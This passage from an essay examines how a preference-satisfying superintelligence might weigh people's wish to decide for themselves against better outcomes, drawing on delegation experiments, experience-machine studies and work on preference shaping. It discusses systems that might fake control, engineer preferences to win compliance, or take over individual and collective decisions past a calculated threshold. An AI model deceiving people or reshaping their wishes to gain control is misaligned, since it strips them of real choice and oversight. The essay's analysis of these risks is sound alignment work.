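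Dietvorst and colleagues expected the option to appeal to people who wanted to correct the model's mistakes. This practical reason for wanting control would disappear if a system made no mistakes that people could spot. But it doesn't explain the results very well, because someone who wants to correct large mistakes should want to make large adjustments. Many participants may just have wanted some part in the result. If so, a limit of 2 percentiles did satisfy them, since it let them change the forecast.

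A small amount of control would not satisfy someone who wanted the final say, and few participants probably cared much about having it over a stranger's maths score. A student deciding between medicine and music is unlikely to feel she has chosen her career just because she can move the start date by two weeks.

### Choices that don't affect the reward

People also like having choices that bring them nothing extra. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) showed participants cues that signalled whether they were about to make a choice. Participants liked the choice cues more than the others, although the money was the same either way, as *Choosing to choose or not* (2022) notes. When they expected a choice, they also had more activity in circuits that connect the brain's cortex to the striatum, a region involved in reward. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During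 Reward Learning* reported a similar result in the putamen, part of the striatum.

So people seem to look forward to choosing even when it gains them nothing. But ratings of cues and brain scans can't measure how much they would give up for a choice. The studies also don't show that these small pleasures make up for large losses. An airline passenger can enjoy choosing between two meals and still mind just as much that the airline has cancelled their connecting flight.

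The appeal of choosing may also depend partly on its effects. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* found that this motivation also depended on how controllable the environment was. A system that offered pleasant but inconsequential choices might please people many times a day while doing nothing to satisfy their wish to decide where they live.

### Feeling in control and being in control

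Suppose an office thermostat is not connected to anything. A worker turns it up, feels warmer and goes back to work. She has got what she wanted if her preference was only about her own experience, namely to feel comfortable. But if she wanted to set the temperature, that was a preference about the world, and it is unmet even if she never finds out that the thermostat does nothing.

Theories of well-being differ on whether the fake thermostat has made the worker worse off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes two theories based on desire. On the standard one, a person's life goes better when the world is as they want it to be, so she is worse off. On a subjective version, a person's life goes better when they believe they are getting what they want, so she is not. Hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, also implies that she is no worse off.

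A superintelligence that aimed to satisfy preferences in the standard sense might still come to treat a fake control as a success if it relied on what people told it, because people who wrongly believe they are in control would give the same answers as people who are. Whether people got real or apparent control could therefore depend on how the designers measured satisfaction as well as on what they meant by it.

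The best-known argument that people want more than experiences comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagined a tank where people with electrodes on their brains would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would believe it was really happening. He thought people would refuse to spend their lives in the machine, partly because they want to do things and not just feel as though they are doing them. In a later version, from 1989, he applied this to choice, writing that part of what people want to be real is "our actually (and freely) choosing, not merely the appearance of that".

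Nozick also imagined a result machine, which produces in the real world whatever its user would have produced. It could produce a novel that people could read, but the user would not have written it. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines live people's lives for them. A superintelligence that ran someone's life exactly as they would have run it would be a lot like this machine. The results would be real, but the person might still object that they had not done any of it.

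Nozick thought that contact with reality matters whether or not people want it. A preference-satisfying system could give it weight only to the extent that people want it, and some may not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on the standard desire theory, anyone who wants to enter an experience machine would be better off inside. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) similarly questions the common view that the thought experiment is a problem only for hedonists. For a system that goes by preferences, it matters a great deal how many people want contact with reality and how much they would give up for it.

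### Who would enter the machine

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Dan Weijers, 2013) reports that 84 percent of 79 students given Nozick's original story preferred reality. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had suspected that people refuse the machine mainly because of status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 he reversed the story, telling students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave.

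Weijers tried to reduce the same bias by asking students to advise a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. Boris had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences there, and must now choose between life inside and outside the machine for good. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared a machine with a pill.

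| The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original story | 16% |
| Already in a machine, with a maximum-security prison outside | 87% |
| Already in a machine, with a millionaire's life in Monaco outside | 50% |
| Advice to Boris, who is far happier in the machine | 55% |
| Advice to Boris, who is equally happy either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven's machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven's pill | 53% |

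The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses De Brigard's 87 percent as evidence of status quo bias, but those students had a good reason to stay, since they were told they would otherwise wake up in prison. The Monaco version is better evidence, because half of the students chose to stay even though they would have been rich in reality. But each version had only 24 students, and leaving would also have meant losing everyone they knew.

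In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) broke down the gap of about 40 percentage points between responses to Nozick's story and responses to Weijers's own story about Boris. Removing the status quo accounted for 12 points, advising a stranger instead of choosing for oneself for another 12, and removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story for the remaining 16. Attachment to the status quo is one of several causes, and perhaps not the largest.

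Attachment to other people also seems to be a large part of why many people choose reality. Weijers asked 140 American adults about a cleaned-up version of Nozick's machine, and 42 percent said that accepting a permanent place would be best for them. When he told another 101 people that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68 percent said the same.

*The experience machine and the expertise defense* mentions people who would not enter the experience machine themselves but would advise a stranger to. People might likewise approve of apparent control for others but object to it for themselves. A system that asked everyone what would be best for people in general could therefore find more support for deception than people's preferences for their own lives justify.

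Rowland's result suggests that people value reality, although participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, because people who didn't care would presumably have split about evenly, not 73 to 8, and only one of the 73 explained that they would have picked a third option. The larger problem is that Boris gave up nothing by living in reality. Many people may want reality only when they give up nothing for it, as with relying on themselves in the quiz experiment. Most chose reality when the two lives were equally happy, but only about half did when the machine was much more enjoyable.

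According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experience pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive. Responses to it suggest that people object less to artificial pleasure than to losing touch with the world. Apparent control is more like the experience machine, because it works only if people are wrong about what they are doing.

None of these comparisons isolates control, because the machine also replaces people's friends and achievements. Two versions of Weijers's story about Boris come closer. In the earlier version, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60 percent of 124 students thought Boris should enter. In the later version, people only felt as though they made autonomous decisions, and 55 percent thought he should enter. If students had cared a lot about whether the decisions were real, the share should have fallen further. But Weijers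 ran the two versions in different years with different students, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The students were also thinking about Boris's decisions, not their own.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that status quo bias and dislike of risk may explain why people refuse the experience machine. Even if he is right, a system meant to satisfy people's preferences could not simply ignore the refusal. Wanting to keep the life one has is also a preference, and it is a mistake only if it rests on a false belief or the person would give it up on reflection.

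These experiments suggest that most people prefer real control to apparent control, all else being equal, but that many would accept apparent control in exchange for a much better life. People who knowingly accept that exchange have made a real decision about how to live. A system that deceived them without asking would take away that decision as well as their control, so it could not justify the deception by pointing out that many people would have agreed to it.

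### Making people easier to satisfy

Attachment to the status quo makes people want to keep whatever they already have. People who make their own decisions now would want to go on making them, but people who grew up with only the appearance of control might be content with that. A system could therefore deal with people's wish to decide for themselves by changing what they are used to.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people come to want less because they cannot have more. If a manager turns down every request to choose shifts, the staff may eventually stop wanting to choose. The manager no longer hears complaints, but it would be odd to say that she has satisfied her staff. Kanwal and Tran (2026) note in *Constructive Alignment* that feminist and critical race scholars refuse to take at face value preferences about obedience or speaking up for oneself when unequal power has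 shaped them.

Adapting one's wishes to circumstances isn't always a loss. Someone who fails to become an astronaut may come to love teaching, and few people would say they should go back to being disappointed. Engineered preferences, which someone else produces on purpose for their own benefit, are more troubling.

Whether a system would gain by changing people's preferences depends on how it measures value. Suppose keeping a decision is worth 8 to someone, and the system could improve the outcome by 5 if it decided for them. A system that adds up the value of what the person gets would leave them the decision. It would gain nothing by removing the person's wish to decide, because it could then achieve only 5 instead of 8.

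A system that tries to minimise unmet wishes would instead remove the person's wish to decide, then take the decision itself. If it left the decision to them, they would miss an improvement worth 5. If it took the decision while they still wanted to make it, it would frustrate a wish worth 8. Removing the wish first leaves nothing unmet.

Adding up satisfaction can also go wrong, because the system could replace the wish instead of removing it. If it made the person care just as strongly about picking the colour of a bridge, it could improve the outcome (worth 5) and let them pick the colour (worth 8), for a total of 13. Both scoring methods go wrong because they leave out the person's present objection to having their wishes changed.

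Kanwal and Tran argue that current methods for training AI to satisfy preferences have this gap. If success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects people looks the same as one that gains compliance "by shaping what humans come to want". Their alternative treats what people want as part of the situation the AI acts on:

*next state of (world, preferences, beliefs) depends on the present state of all three, the AI's action, and how it presents options to the person*

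The usual approach treats people's preferences as a fixed target. Kanwal and Tran think any system people use a lot will affect what they want, so the aim should be to limit that influence rather than prevent it altogether.

They also divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals to a person's sense of who they are and their most general values. The wish to decide can differ between layers. Someone who is tired may want the AI to pick dinner, answer their messages and plan the weekend, and still think of themselves as a person who runs their own life. A system that learned mainly from short-term wants would keep taking over that person's decisions.

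Kanwal and Tran would limit how much conflict a system may create between the layers. But a system can also reduce conflict by changing the deeper layer. Someone who no longer thinks of themselves as independent has no reason to mind that the AI plans every weekend.

### Whether using AI weakens the wish

In the third forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, having a little control at first seems to have made people more willing to give it up later. Of the participants who could change the model's first ten forecasts, 30 percent chose to use the model unchanged for the next ten, compared with 12 percent of those who had never been able to change the forecasts.

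However, participants who could not change the forecasts also made none of their own, so they never learned how inaccurate they were. The others may have handed over the task because experience had lowered their opinion of their own accuracy. If so, their wish to decide may have been as strong as before.

Evidence from everyday use is less direct. The favourable ratings in Anthropic's study of disempowerment came from single conversations, so they cannot show whether people's wish to decide for themselves fades over months.

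Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. They also cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. These findings make it more plausible that such systems could also change how much people want to decide for themselves, but neither study measured that effect.

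Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to use an AI assistant heavily or lightly for several months. Before and after, they would measure how much participants would pay to make a decision themselves and how well they decided without help. They would need both measures because the wish to decide and the ability to do so could change separately. Someone might forget how to manage their money and still hate letting anyone else do it, or remain capable but lose interest.

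If heavy users of AI came to care less about deciding for themselves, that alone would not show that the AI had harmed them. They might have found that they never enjoyed some decisions, such as choosing an insurance policy. It would be more worrying if they had also become less able to judge whether the AI was serving them well.

### Which wishes should count

The simplest remedy is to count only the preferences people have now, or had before the system could influence them, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. But people also change for good reasons. Someone who enjoys managing their savings at thirty may be tired of it at seventy, and a system that counted only the earlier preference would keep making them do it. Present preferences may also already be adaptive, like those of the staff who gave up asking for shifts.

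Counting later preferences creates the opposite problem, because the system may have produced them. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit, which they call reflective endorsement, on how dissatisfied a person may be when they look back on what happened. It would protect someone who welcomed the AI's help at the time and regretted it afterwards. But the humanoids' patients in *With Folded Hands* would presumably say they were glad of the operation.

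Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence itself:

*influence at a given time = distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under a baseline*

The system may not exceed a fixed amount of influence at any step or in total. What counts as influence depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran think should vary with the setting. For a teaching system, the baseline might be the influence of a human tutor. Any decline the system causes in people's wish to decide for themselves counts as influence if the baseline is life without AI, but much of that decline might count as normal if the baseline is life with an ordinary, convenient assistant.

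A general limit could also miss a change in this one preference, because a system could use its whole allowance to weaken the wish to decide and leave everything else alone. The formula also compares expected preferences, so a system equally likely to make someone much more docile or much more independent could appear to have no influence.

Under another of their limits, epistemic integrity, a system should not increase people's factual errors about matters that shape what they want. This would rule out many kinds of apparent control, because they depend on people being wrong about whether they are deciding. It would not stop a system from weakening people's wish to decide without deceiving them. For example, people could lose interest in deciding if they had an assistant that was always right, always available and never pushy.

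Kanwal and Tran would also have the system keep people's options open while it is unsure what they want. Like the robot's reason to wait in the off-switch game, this protection weakens as the system becomes more certain. It helps most at the beginning, when the system has had the least time to change anyone.

A much stricter rule, from Carroll and colleagues, lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standard of every preference the person might come to have. No engineered preference could then justify an action that the person would reject under their present preferences. But doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and almost any useful action fails by some possible standard. A system that followed the rule would hardly ever help people, and that would probably be the main reason they stayed in control.

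A more promising remedy is to take into account people's preferences about how their preferences change. Someone might be happy for an AI to change their taste in music but not to make them less interested in running their own life. Kanwal and Tran call limits like those above "meta-preferences", but they mean general limits set by designers. A system could instead let people set their own limits, which would be a better fit for a preference about who decides than imposing the same protection on everyone.

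But a system can also influence people's preferences about which changes to their wishes they would accept. Many people have never thought about this, so they would form an opinion when asked. Kanwal and Tran point to decades of research showing that the wording of a question, the order of the options and the method of asking affect the answer. A system that wanted permission to weaken someone's wish to decide might get it without lying, just by choosing when and how to ask.

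It would therefore help if people gave these instructions before the system had much influence on them, and if someone other than the system asked the questions. People would also need a way to revise their instructions, since otherwise they would be bound by what they chose when they were younger. A waiting period away from the system might reduce its influence on a revision, though a person who had depended on it for years might find the wait very hard.

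## How much weight the wish would carry against better outcomes

Suppose a superintelligence doesn't try to change people's wish to decide for themselves and gives that wish full weight. It would still take over any decision where it could improve the outcome by more than people value making the decision themselves. How many decisions people kept would therefore depend on how strongly they want to decide, which experiments measure roughly, and on how much better the system's decisions would be, which nobody knows.

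### A threshold for taking over

In the delegation game of Bartling and colleagues, the decision right was worth an extra 16.7 percent to the average principal. A system could turn that figure into a rule:

*take over only if the system's option is worth more than 1.167 × the person's own choice*

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat, and the one she would pick is worth 100 to her, leaving aside the value of choosing it herself. Choosing it herself brings the total to 116.7. If the system could find her a flat worth 110 on the same measure, it should leave the choice to her, because taking over would leave her 6.7 worse off overall. If it could find one worth 150, it should take over, because she would be 33.3 better off even after losing the choice.

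The quiz experiment supports a similar threshold, although its figures need converting. Owens and colleagues found that people gave up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to keep control. That is a share of the larger amount, the one they could have had, while the threshold is a share of the smaller amount they settled for. Someone who gives up 15 percent of 100 has 85 left, and 100 is 17.6 percent more than 85. In general:

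*threshold = sacrifice ÷ (1 − sacrifice)*

A sacrifice of 8 to 15 percent thus corresponds to a threshold of about 9 to 18 percent. The experiment with coloured shapes implies a higher threshold, because participants thought their own guess was worth about £5.65 but required £8.15 to give it up, which is 44 percent more.

The largest of these studies, Freundt, Herz and Kopp's *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), found a much lower figure. Like Meemann's study, it measured what people would pay to choose between two gambles they liked equally instead of having someone else choose. The 1,422 participants would pay an average of 5 percent of the gamble's expected value. Those who kept the choice took each gamble about half of the time, as one would expect if they liked both equally. The task was also much simpler than the delegation game, so mistakes are less likely to have inflated the result.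 But principals in the delegation game ran a project and set their own effort, and people may value that more than picking one of two gambles. With a threshold of 5 percent, even a flat worth 110 would outweigh the woman's wish to choose for herself.

She could not keep it against a flat worth 150 under any of these thresholds, and a superintelligence might often have a larger advantage than that. Suppose its advantage over people's own choices was spread evenly between zero and some maximum. With a threshold of 16.7 percent, people would keep a third of their decisions if the maximum were 50 percent, one in twelve if it were 200 percent, and fewer than one in fifty if the system's best options were worth ten times their own. The decisions they kept would mainly be those where the system could hardly improve on their own choice.

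A choice can be important even when the options are nearly tied. A student may be equally suited to medicine and music, so the system couldn't choose better than she could, even though the choice will shape her life. But a system that could foresee how each career would turn out would probably find fewer ties than she does.

### Comparing the system with someone who has its advice

The rule so far compares the system's choice with what a person would choose alone. It would be fairer to compare it with what the woman would choose after hearing the system's advice, because a system that can find her a better flat can also tell her about it.

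Suppose the advice raises the value of her choice from 100 to 140, short of the 150 that the system's own choice would give her, perhaps because she overrates the view from another flat. She still decides, so the premium applies and her choice is worth 163 to her (140 × 1.167). That is more than 150, so the system should advise her and leave the decision with her.

This is the strongest reply to the claim that a large advantage would leave people to decide only between nearly equal options. Imperfect advice can be enough. The table shows how much of the system's advantage the advice has to pass on to someone whose unaided choice is worth 100.

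| Premium for deciding | If the system's option is worth 150 | If the system's option is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 95% |
| 16.7% | 57% | 84% |
| 44% | 8% | 66% |

With a premium of 16.7 percent, the required share never rises above 86 percent, however capable the system becomes. People could therefore keep making decisions of every size themselves, even if the system were vastly better at it, provided it could convey most of what it knew. They could get the full benefit by following its recommendations. Someone who followed them nine times in ten, and otherwise chose as they would have alone, would get 90 percent of the advantage on average.

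But someone who always follows advice may not value the final say as much. A chief executive who buys whatever cars the fleet manager suggests could refuse, yet the fleet manager effectively picks the cars. Whether this matters depends on why people want to decide. If they mainly dislike interference, as Neri and Rommeswinkel concluded in *Freedom, Power and Interference*, the premium should stay the same, because advice that one can ignore is not interference. If they want to rely on themselves, as Ferreira and colleagues concluded, approving a recommendation may do less for them. If approval carried only half the usual premium, the woman's advised choice would be worth about 152, barely more than the system's 150.

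The argument fails when advice cannot reach people in time. If a child runs in front of a car, the system has to compare its own braking with what the driver would do unaided. It could ask drivers beforehand whether they want it to brake in emergencies, so that they would decide the policy but not each case.

People can decide whether to follow advice on a complex question, because a recommendation can be simple even when the reasons for it are not. A patient, for example, can decide to take a drug without understanding its chemistry. This is harder with tasks made up of thousands of small adjustments, such as balancing an electricity grid from second to second. Nobody could consider advice on each adjustment, so people could only decide whether to hand over the whole task and what they wanted from it. The same is true of easy decisions that are too numerous to be worth anyone's attention.

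People may also refuse to listen. If the woman ignores the system, her choice is still worth 100, and under the rule the system would pick a flat for her over her objections. But her refusal is evidence of how much she values choosing. If she believes that the system's flat is worth 150 to her and still wants to choose her own, choosing must be worth more than 50 to her, and the system shouldn't use the average premium. If she doesn't believe it, she may value choosing no more than anyone else and be making a serious mistake. So when a decision affects only the person making it, the system should normally accept a refusal from someone who accepts the facts. The threshold matters mostly for people whom the system cannot inform or convince. Wright's patient is an awkward exception, because fear can lead someone to refuse a treatment they know they should have.

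### From a few euros to years of life

Applying a laboratory threshold of 16.7 percent to medical decisions would let patients give up a surprising amount of life to choose for themselves. If the treatment a patient would choose gives them 30 more years, they could give up as many as five additional years. They should keep the decision if the system's treatment would give them 34 years, and lose it if that treatment would give them 40.

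As in the delegation game, the result also depends on what the percentage is measured against. If the patient would live for 24 years without treatment, their chosen treatment adds only six. A premium of 16.7 percent on those six years is worth one year, so the system should take over if its own treatment would give them more than 31. The same percentage can therefore justify giving up one year or five, and the experiments provide no way to choose between them.

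There is also little evidence from larger stakes. Freundt and colleagues repeated their experiment in a Swiss laboratory with considerably higher stakes, and the average premium, measured in points, did not differ significantly. But those participants still received only about 24 Swiss francs.

A system would do better to ask patients about medical decisions than to extrapolate from gambles. It could ask how much longer its choice would have to let them live before they would prefer it to choose for them. Their answers would be hypothetical, but would at least concern the right kind of decision.

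### People who don't fit the average

The average premium of 5 percent in the study by Freundt and colleagues conceals a disagreement about whether choosing is a benefit at all:

| What participants would pay for | Share of participants | Average payment, as a share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| To choose for themselves | 53.8% | 14% |
| Neither | 19.1% | none |
| To have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

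A system that applied a 5 percent threshold to everyone would often be wrong in both directions. It would take over at 110 from many people who would rather have kept the choice. It would also leave choices to people who did not want them, some of whom would have preferred the system to choose even if its option were slightly worse than their own. The median participant would have paid less than 1 percent to choose, so the average mostly reflects people who cared a lot.

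The system could not easily guess who those people were. Men paid more than women on average, and people who were more willing to take risks paid more, but other characteristics explained little. The payments were also unrelated to scores on standard questionnaires about how much control people feel they have or want. A system would have to learn from each person's choices, but only about half of the participants chose consistently enough to show exactly which gambles they valued equally.

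Knowing someone's nationality would help a little in estimating how much they care about choosing. Freundt and Herz found suggestive evidence that firms are more decentralised in countries where people care more about it. This makes it more likely that the preference matters outside experiments, although a sample of nine countries is too small to show much about the cause.

The premium also depends on who or what would take over. When Freundt and colleagues let participants hand the choice to a coin toss instead of a person, the average payment fell by half, to about 2.5 percent, and among the most consistent participants it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, however, people paid about as much to keep a decision from a computer as from a person. Perhaps people who toss a coin feel they have decided to leave the matter to chance, while people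 who hand a project to a computer feel they have given it up. A superintelligence would be more like the human delegate than the coin because it would choose for reasons, but people who thought of it as equipment might object less to its deciding for them.

Some people may not accept any trade at all. In the study by Freundt and colleagues, 30 participants paid every price they were offered, up to about 45 percent of the gamble's value, though they may just have had limits higher than that. But most voters in the study by Güth and Weck-Hannemann would not sell their vote for any amount, and no threshold is high enough for a preference like that.

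If the decision affected nobody else, a system could easily respect such a preference by leaving the decision alone. But suppose two brothers each insist on deciding where to bury their mother, whatever the consequences. Each wish has infinite weight, so weighing them against each other gives no answer. The system would have to limit how much any one person's preference could count, or use another method such as taking turns or drawing lots.

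Refusing money also doesn't prove that nothing could outweigh a preference. A voter who would never sell her vote may miss an election to take her son to hospital. She might think selling a vote is corrupt, but that some things matter more than voting. To find out how much she cares about deciding for herself, a system would have to offer her a reason she considers respectable for giving that up.

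### Decisions one at a time and a life as a whole

People may also care about being in charge overall in a way that no single decision reveals. The best evidence concerns governments. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Respondents compared seven pairs of imaginary societies that differed in features such as free elections, public health insurance, inequality and the respondent's own income. From these answers, the researchers estimated that people would need extra income equal to 168 percent of the average national income in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France to prefer a society without free elections.

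So if self-government is worth 100, people would give it up only for something worth roughly 300, compared with 116.7 for a project in the delegation game. But the incomes in the survey ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so the tripling is extrapolated far beyond anything respondents considered. They probably also expected a government that nobody could vote out to treat them badly, which is a reason to value having a say for the outcomes it brings rather than for its own sake. The French respondents wanted nearly as much to give up public health insurance (200 percent), so this kind of survey also produces large figures for questions that aren't about who decides.

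A trustworthy superintelligence would remove the fear of bad treatment. Even so, if only a tenth of a 200 percent premium came from wanting a say, that would be 20 percent of a person's income. This is more than we would expect from the delegation game, and it applies to far more than one project.

A system that valued each decision separately could miss a preference of this kind. Suppose someone makes 100 decisions a year, each worth 100 if they choose and 150 if the system does. The premium of 16.7 on choosing is smaller than the gain of 50 from letting the system decide, so the system makes all the decisions. But suppose the person also values running their own life at 4,000, and feels they are doing so as long as they make at least 40 of the decisions.

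| Who decides | Outcomes | Premiums for single decisions | Running one's own life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person makes all 100 | 10,000 | 1,670 | 4,000 | 15,670 |
| The system makes all 100 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| The system makes 60, the person 40 | 13,000 | 668 | 4,000 | 17,668 |

The best of these arrangements is for the system to take only 60 decisions. The worst is the one in which the system takes every decision, although each step towards it looked like an improvement.

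The answer changes if the value of feeling that one runs one's own life falls by 40 with each decision lost. The person then loses 56.7 and gains only 50 from each decision the system takes over, so it should take over none. To know how much to take over, a system would need to know how the value of overall control changes as people lose parts of it, which none of the experiments on single decisions measured. The right amount would also depend on whether people could take decisions back.

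### "I decide" and "we decide"

No one can decide alone on matters that affect everyone, such as how to limit climate change. The weight of the wish to decide then depends on whether each person wants to decide personally or wants humans, rather than a superintelligence, to decide.

Suppose there are eight billion people, and a policy that humans would choose is worth 100 points to each of them. The system's policy is worth 110 points to each, a total improvement of 80 billion. If a person would value making the whole decision at 16.7 points, and values a share of it in proportion to its size, one vote in eight billion is worth about two billionths of a point. Everyone's votes together are then worth 16.7 points, the same as if one person had made the decision. That is negligible compared with 80 billion, so the system should take over whenever it can do even slightly better.

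A wish that "we humans decide" does not shrink in this way. If humans choose the policy, everybody who wanted that gets all of what they wanted. If each person values it at 16.7, the total is about 134 billion, which is more than the improvement of 80 billion, so the system should leave the decision to humans. If its policy were worth 150, the improvement would be 400 billion and the system should take over, unless advice could raise the value of what humans chose to about 129 or more. These thresholds are the same as for the woman and her flat, because the benefits and the total value of the wish both grow with the number of people.

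The Cologne study of teams offers a small test of whether people care about deciding for themselves or about their group deciding. If two principals who shared a decision each cared only about their own half of it, they should have valued it about half as much as individuals did. If each cared fully about the pair deciding, they should have valued it just as much as individuals did. The average for all the teams fits the second prediction, but the average for the teams that worked together smoothly fits the first almost exactly. Thirty teams are too few to settle the question, and a study of pairs chatting online tells us little about how people feel about humanity.

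If people value a vote mainly as a sign that they are full members of a community, as some Swiss citizens may, the vote won't necessarily matter less to them as the community grows.

Surveys about national self-rule show that people differ widely in how much they would pay for it. In 2011, according to the BBC's *Scots count price of independence*, 47 percent of Scots would have backed independence if it made no difference to their standard of living. Almost two thirds would have backed it if it made them £500 a year better off, but only 21 percent if it made them £500 worse off. A loss of that size, around 2 percent of a typical full-time salary, was enough to put off more than half of those who would have supported independence at no cost. By 2013, support at a cost of £500 had fallen to 16 percent, according to What Scotland Thinks' *Would you be in favour or against independence*.

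Many supporters of Brexit seemed willing to give up more. *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023) mentions a YouGov poll in which 61 percent of Leave voters said that leaving the European Union was worth significant damage to the British economy. But they had already voted to leave, and many of them also wanted other things from Brexit, such as lower immigration. The poll also didn't define "significant" damage.

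Part of the difference may come from whom people count as "we". A Scot who also felt British would have been governing themselves either way, and both Edinburgh and London had elected parliaments. Handing a decision to a superintelligence would take it away from every human electorate. That is closer to the choice Adserà and colleagues described, in which people demanded far more than £500.

Not everyone would want humans to stay in charge. Adserà and colleagues found a minority in each country who did not favour democracy, and members of a group that its neighbours mistreat might well prefer an impartial machine. Suppose 60 percent of people value human control at 20, 30 percent don't care, and 10 percent value it at minus 30. The average is 9, so the system should take over if that would improve outcomes by 10. If the objections of the last group were not counted, the average would be 12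 and humans would keep the decision. A fairly small group with strong feelings could therefore end human control over a policy, even though most people wanted to keep it.

### Harm to others and the wish to rule them

A person's wish to decide can also conflict with other people's interests. Suppose a landlord's plan for heating his building is worth 100 to him but costs his tenants 30, while the system's plan is worth 110 to him and costs them nothing. If he lived there alone, the premium would raise the value of his own plan to 116.7, and he would keep the decision. Subtracting the tenants' loss leaves 86.7, so the system should take over. He keeps the decision only if the harm to others is smaller than 6.7. The tenants may also want a say in how warm their homes are, and the system has to count that wish as well as his.

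Some people value power over others for its own sake. Freundt and colleagues cite an experiment by Pikulina and Tergiman in which participants paid to determine other people's outcomes. Ferreira and colleagues found no significant desire for power in their own experiment, so the wish may be weak or limited to some people and situations. But the slave owners Adam Smith described had it, and a superintelligence that aimed to satisfy preferences would have to decide how much weight to give it.

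The case for counting the wish is that the system's only aim is to satisfy preferences. Leaving some out because they are ugly would require a moral judgement, and nothing in that aim provides one. It would also be hard to decide which wishes to leave out, because many ordinary ones involve control over other people. Parents want to bring up their children, founders want to run their companies, and voters want laws that bind people who voted against them. In most cases, counting the wish would do little harm because it would be outweighed. A slave owner might gain 20 from ruling someone, but the enslaved person would lose far more.

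But this protection depends on how many people would gain from interfering. If a thousand people would each gain 1 from telling a dissenter how to live, and the dissenter would lose 500, the system should let them. A large enough crowd could outweigh any finite loss. Counting the wish also gives people who want to run other people's lives a claim over more lives than people who want to run only their own.

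If the system were told to ignore every preference about how other people live, it would ignore good wishes along with bad ones, such as the wish that they be free. In *Freedom counts* (2025), Ferreira and co-authors asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as spectators, and most valued freedom in itself. The wish that "we humans decide" is also partly a wish about who governs other people, so ignoring such preferences would remove most of the weight in favour of human control over collective decisions.

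A narrower rule would give no weight to the enjoyment of controlling someone who objects, but would still count what the control achieves. If voters want a speed limit, the rule would count the lives the limit would save. It would also count the voters' wish for people to make the law together, since the drivers who oppose the limit have a vote too. It would not count any pleasure in making those drivers obey. This seems to fit most people's sense of the difference between a democracy and a mob, but designers would have to build the rule in, because a system that only satisfied preferences would count that pleasure too.

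The system could satisfy some people's wish to decide for others without making anyone worse off. More than a quarter of the participants in the study by Freundt and colleagues would have paid to have another person choose for them, and people who enjoy deciding for others could do so. This would not help people whose enjoyment comes from overruling those who want to decide for themselves.
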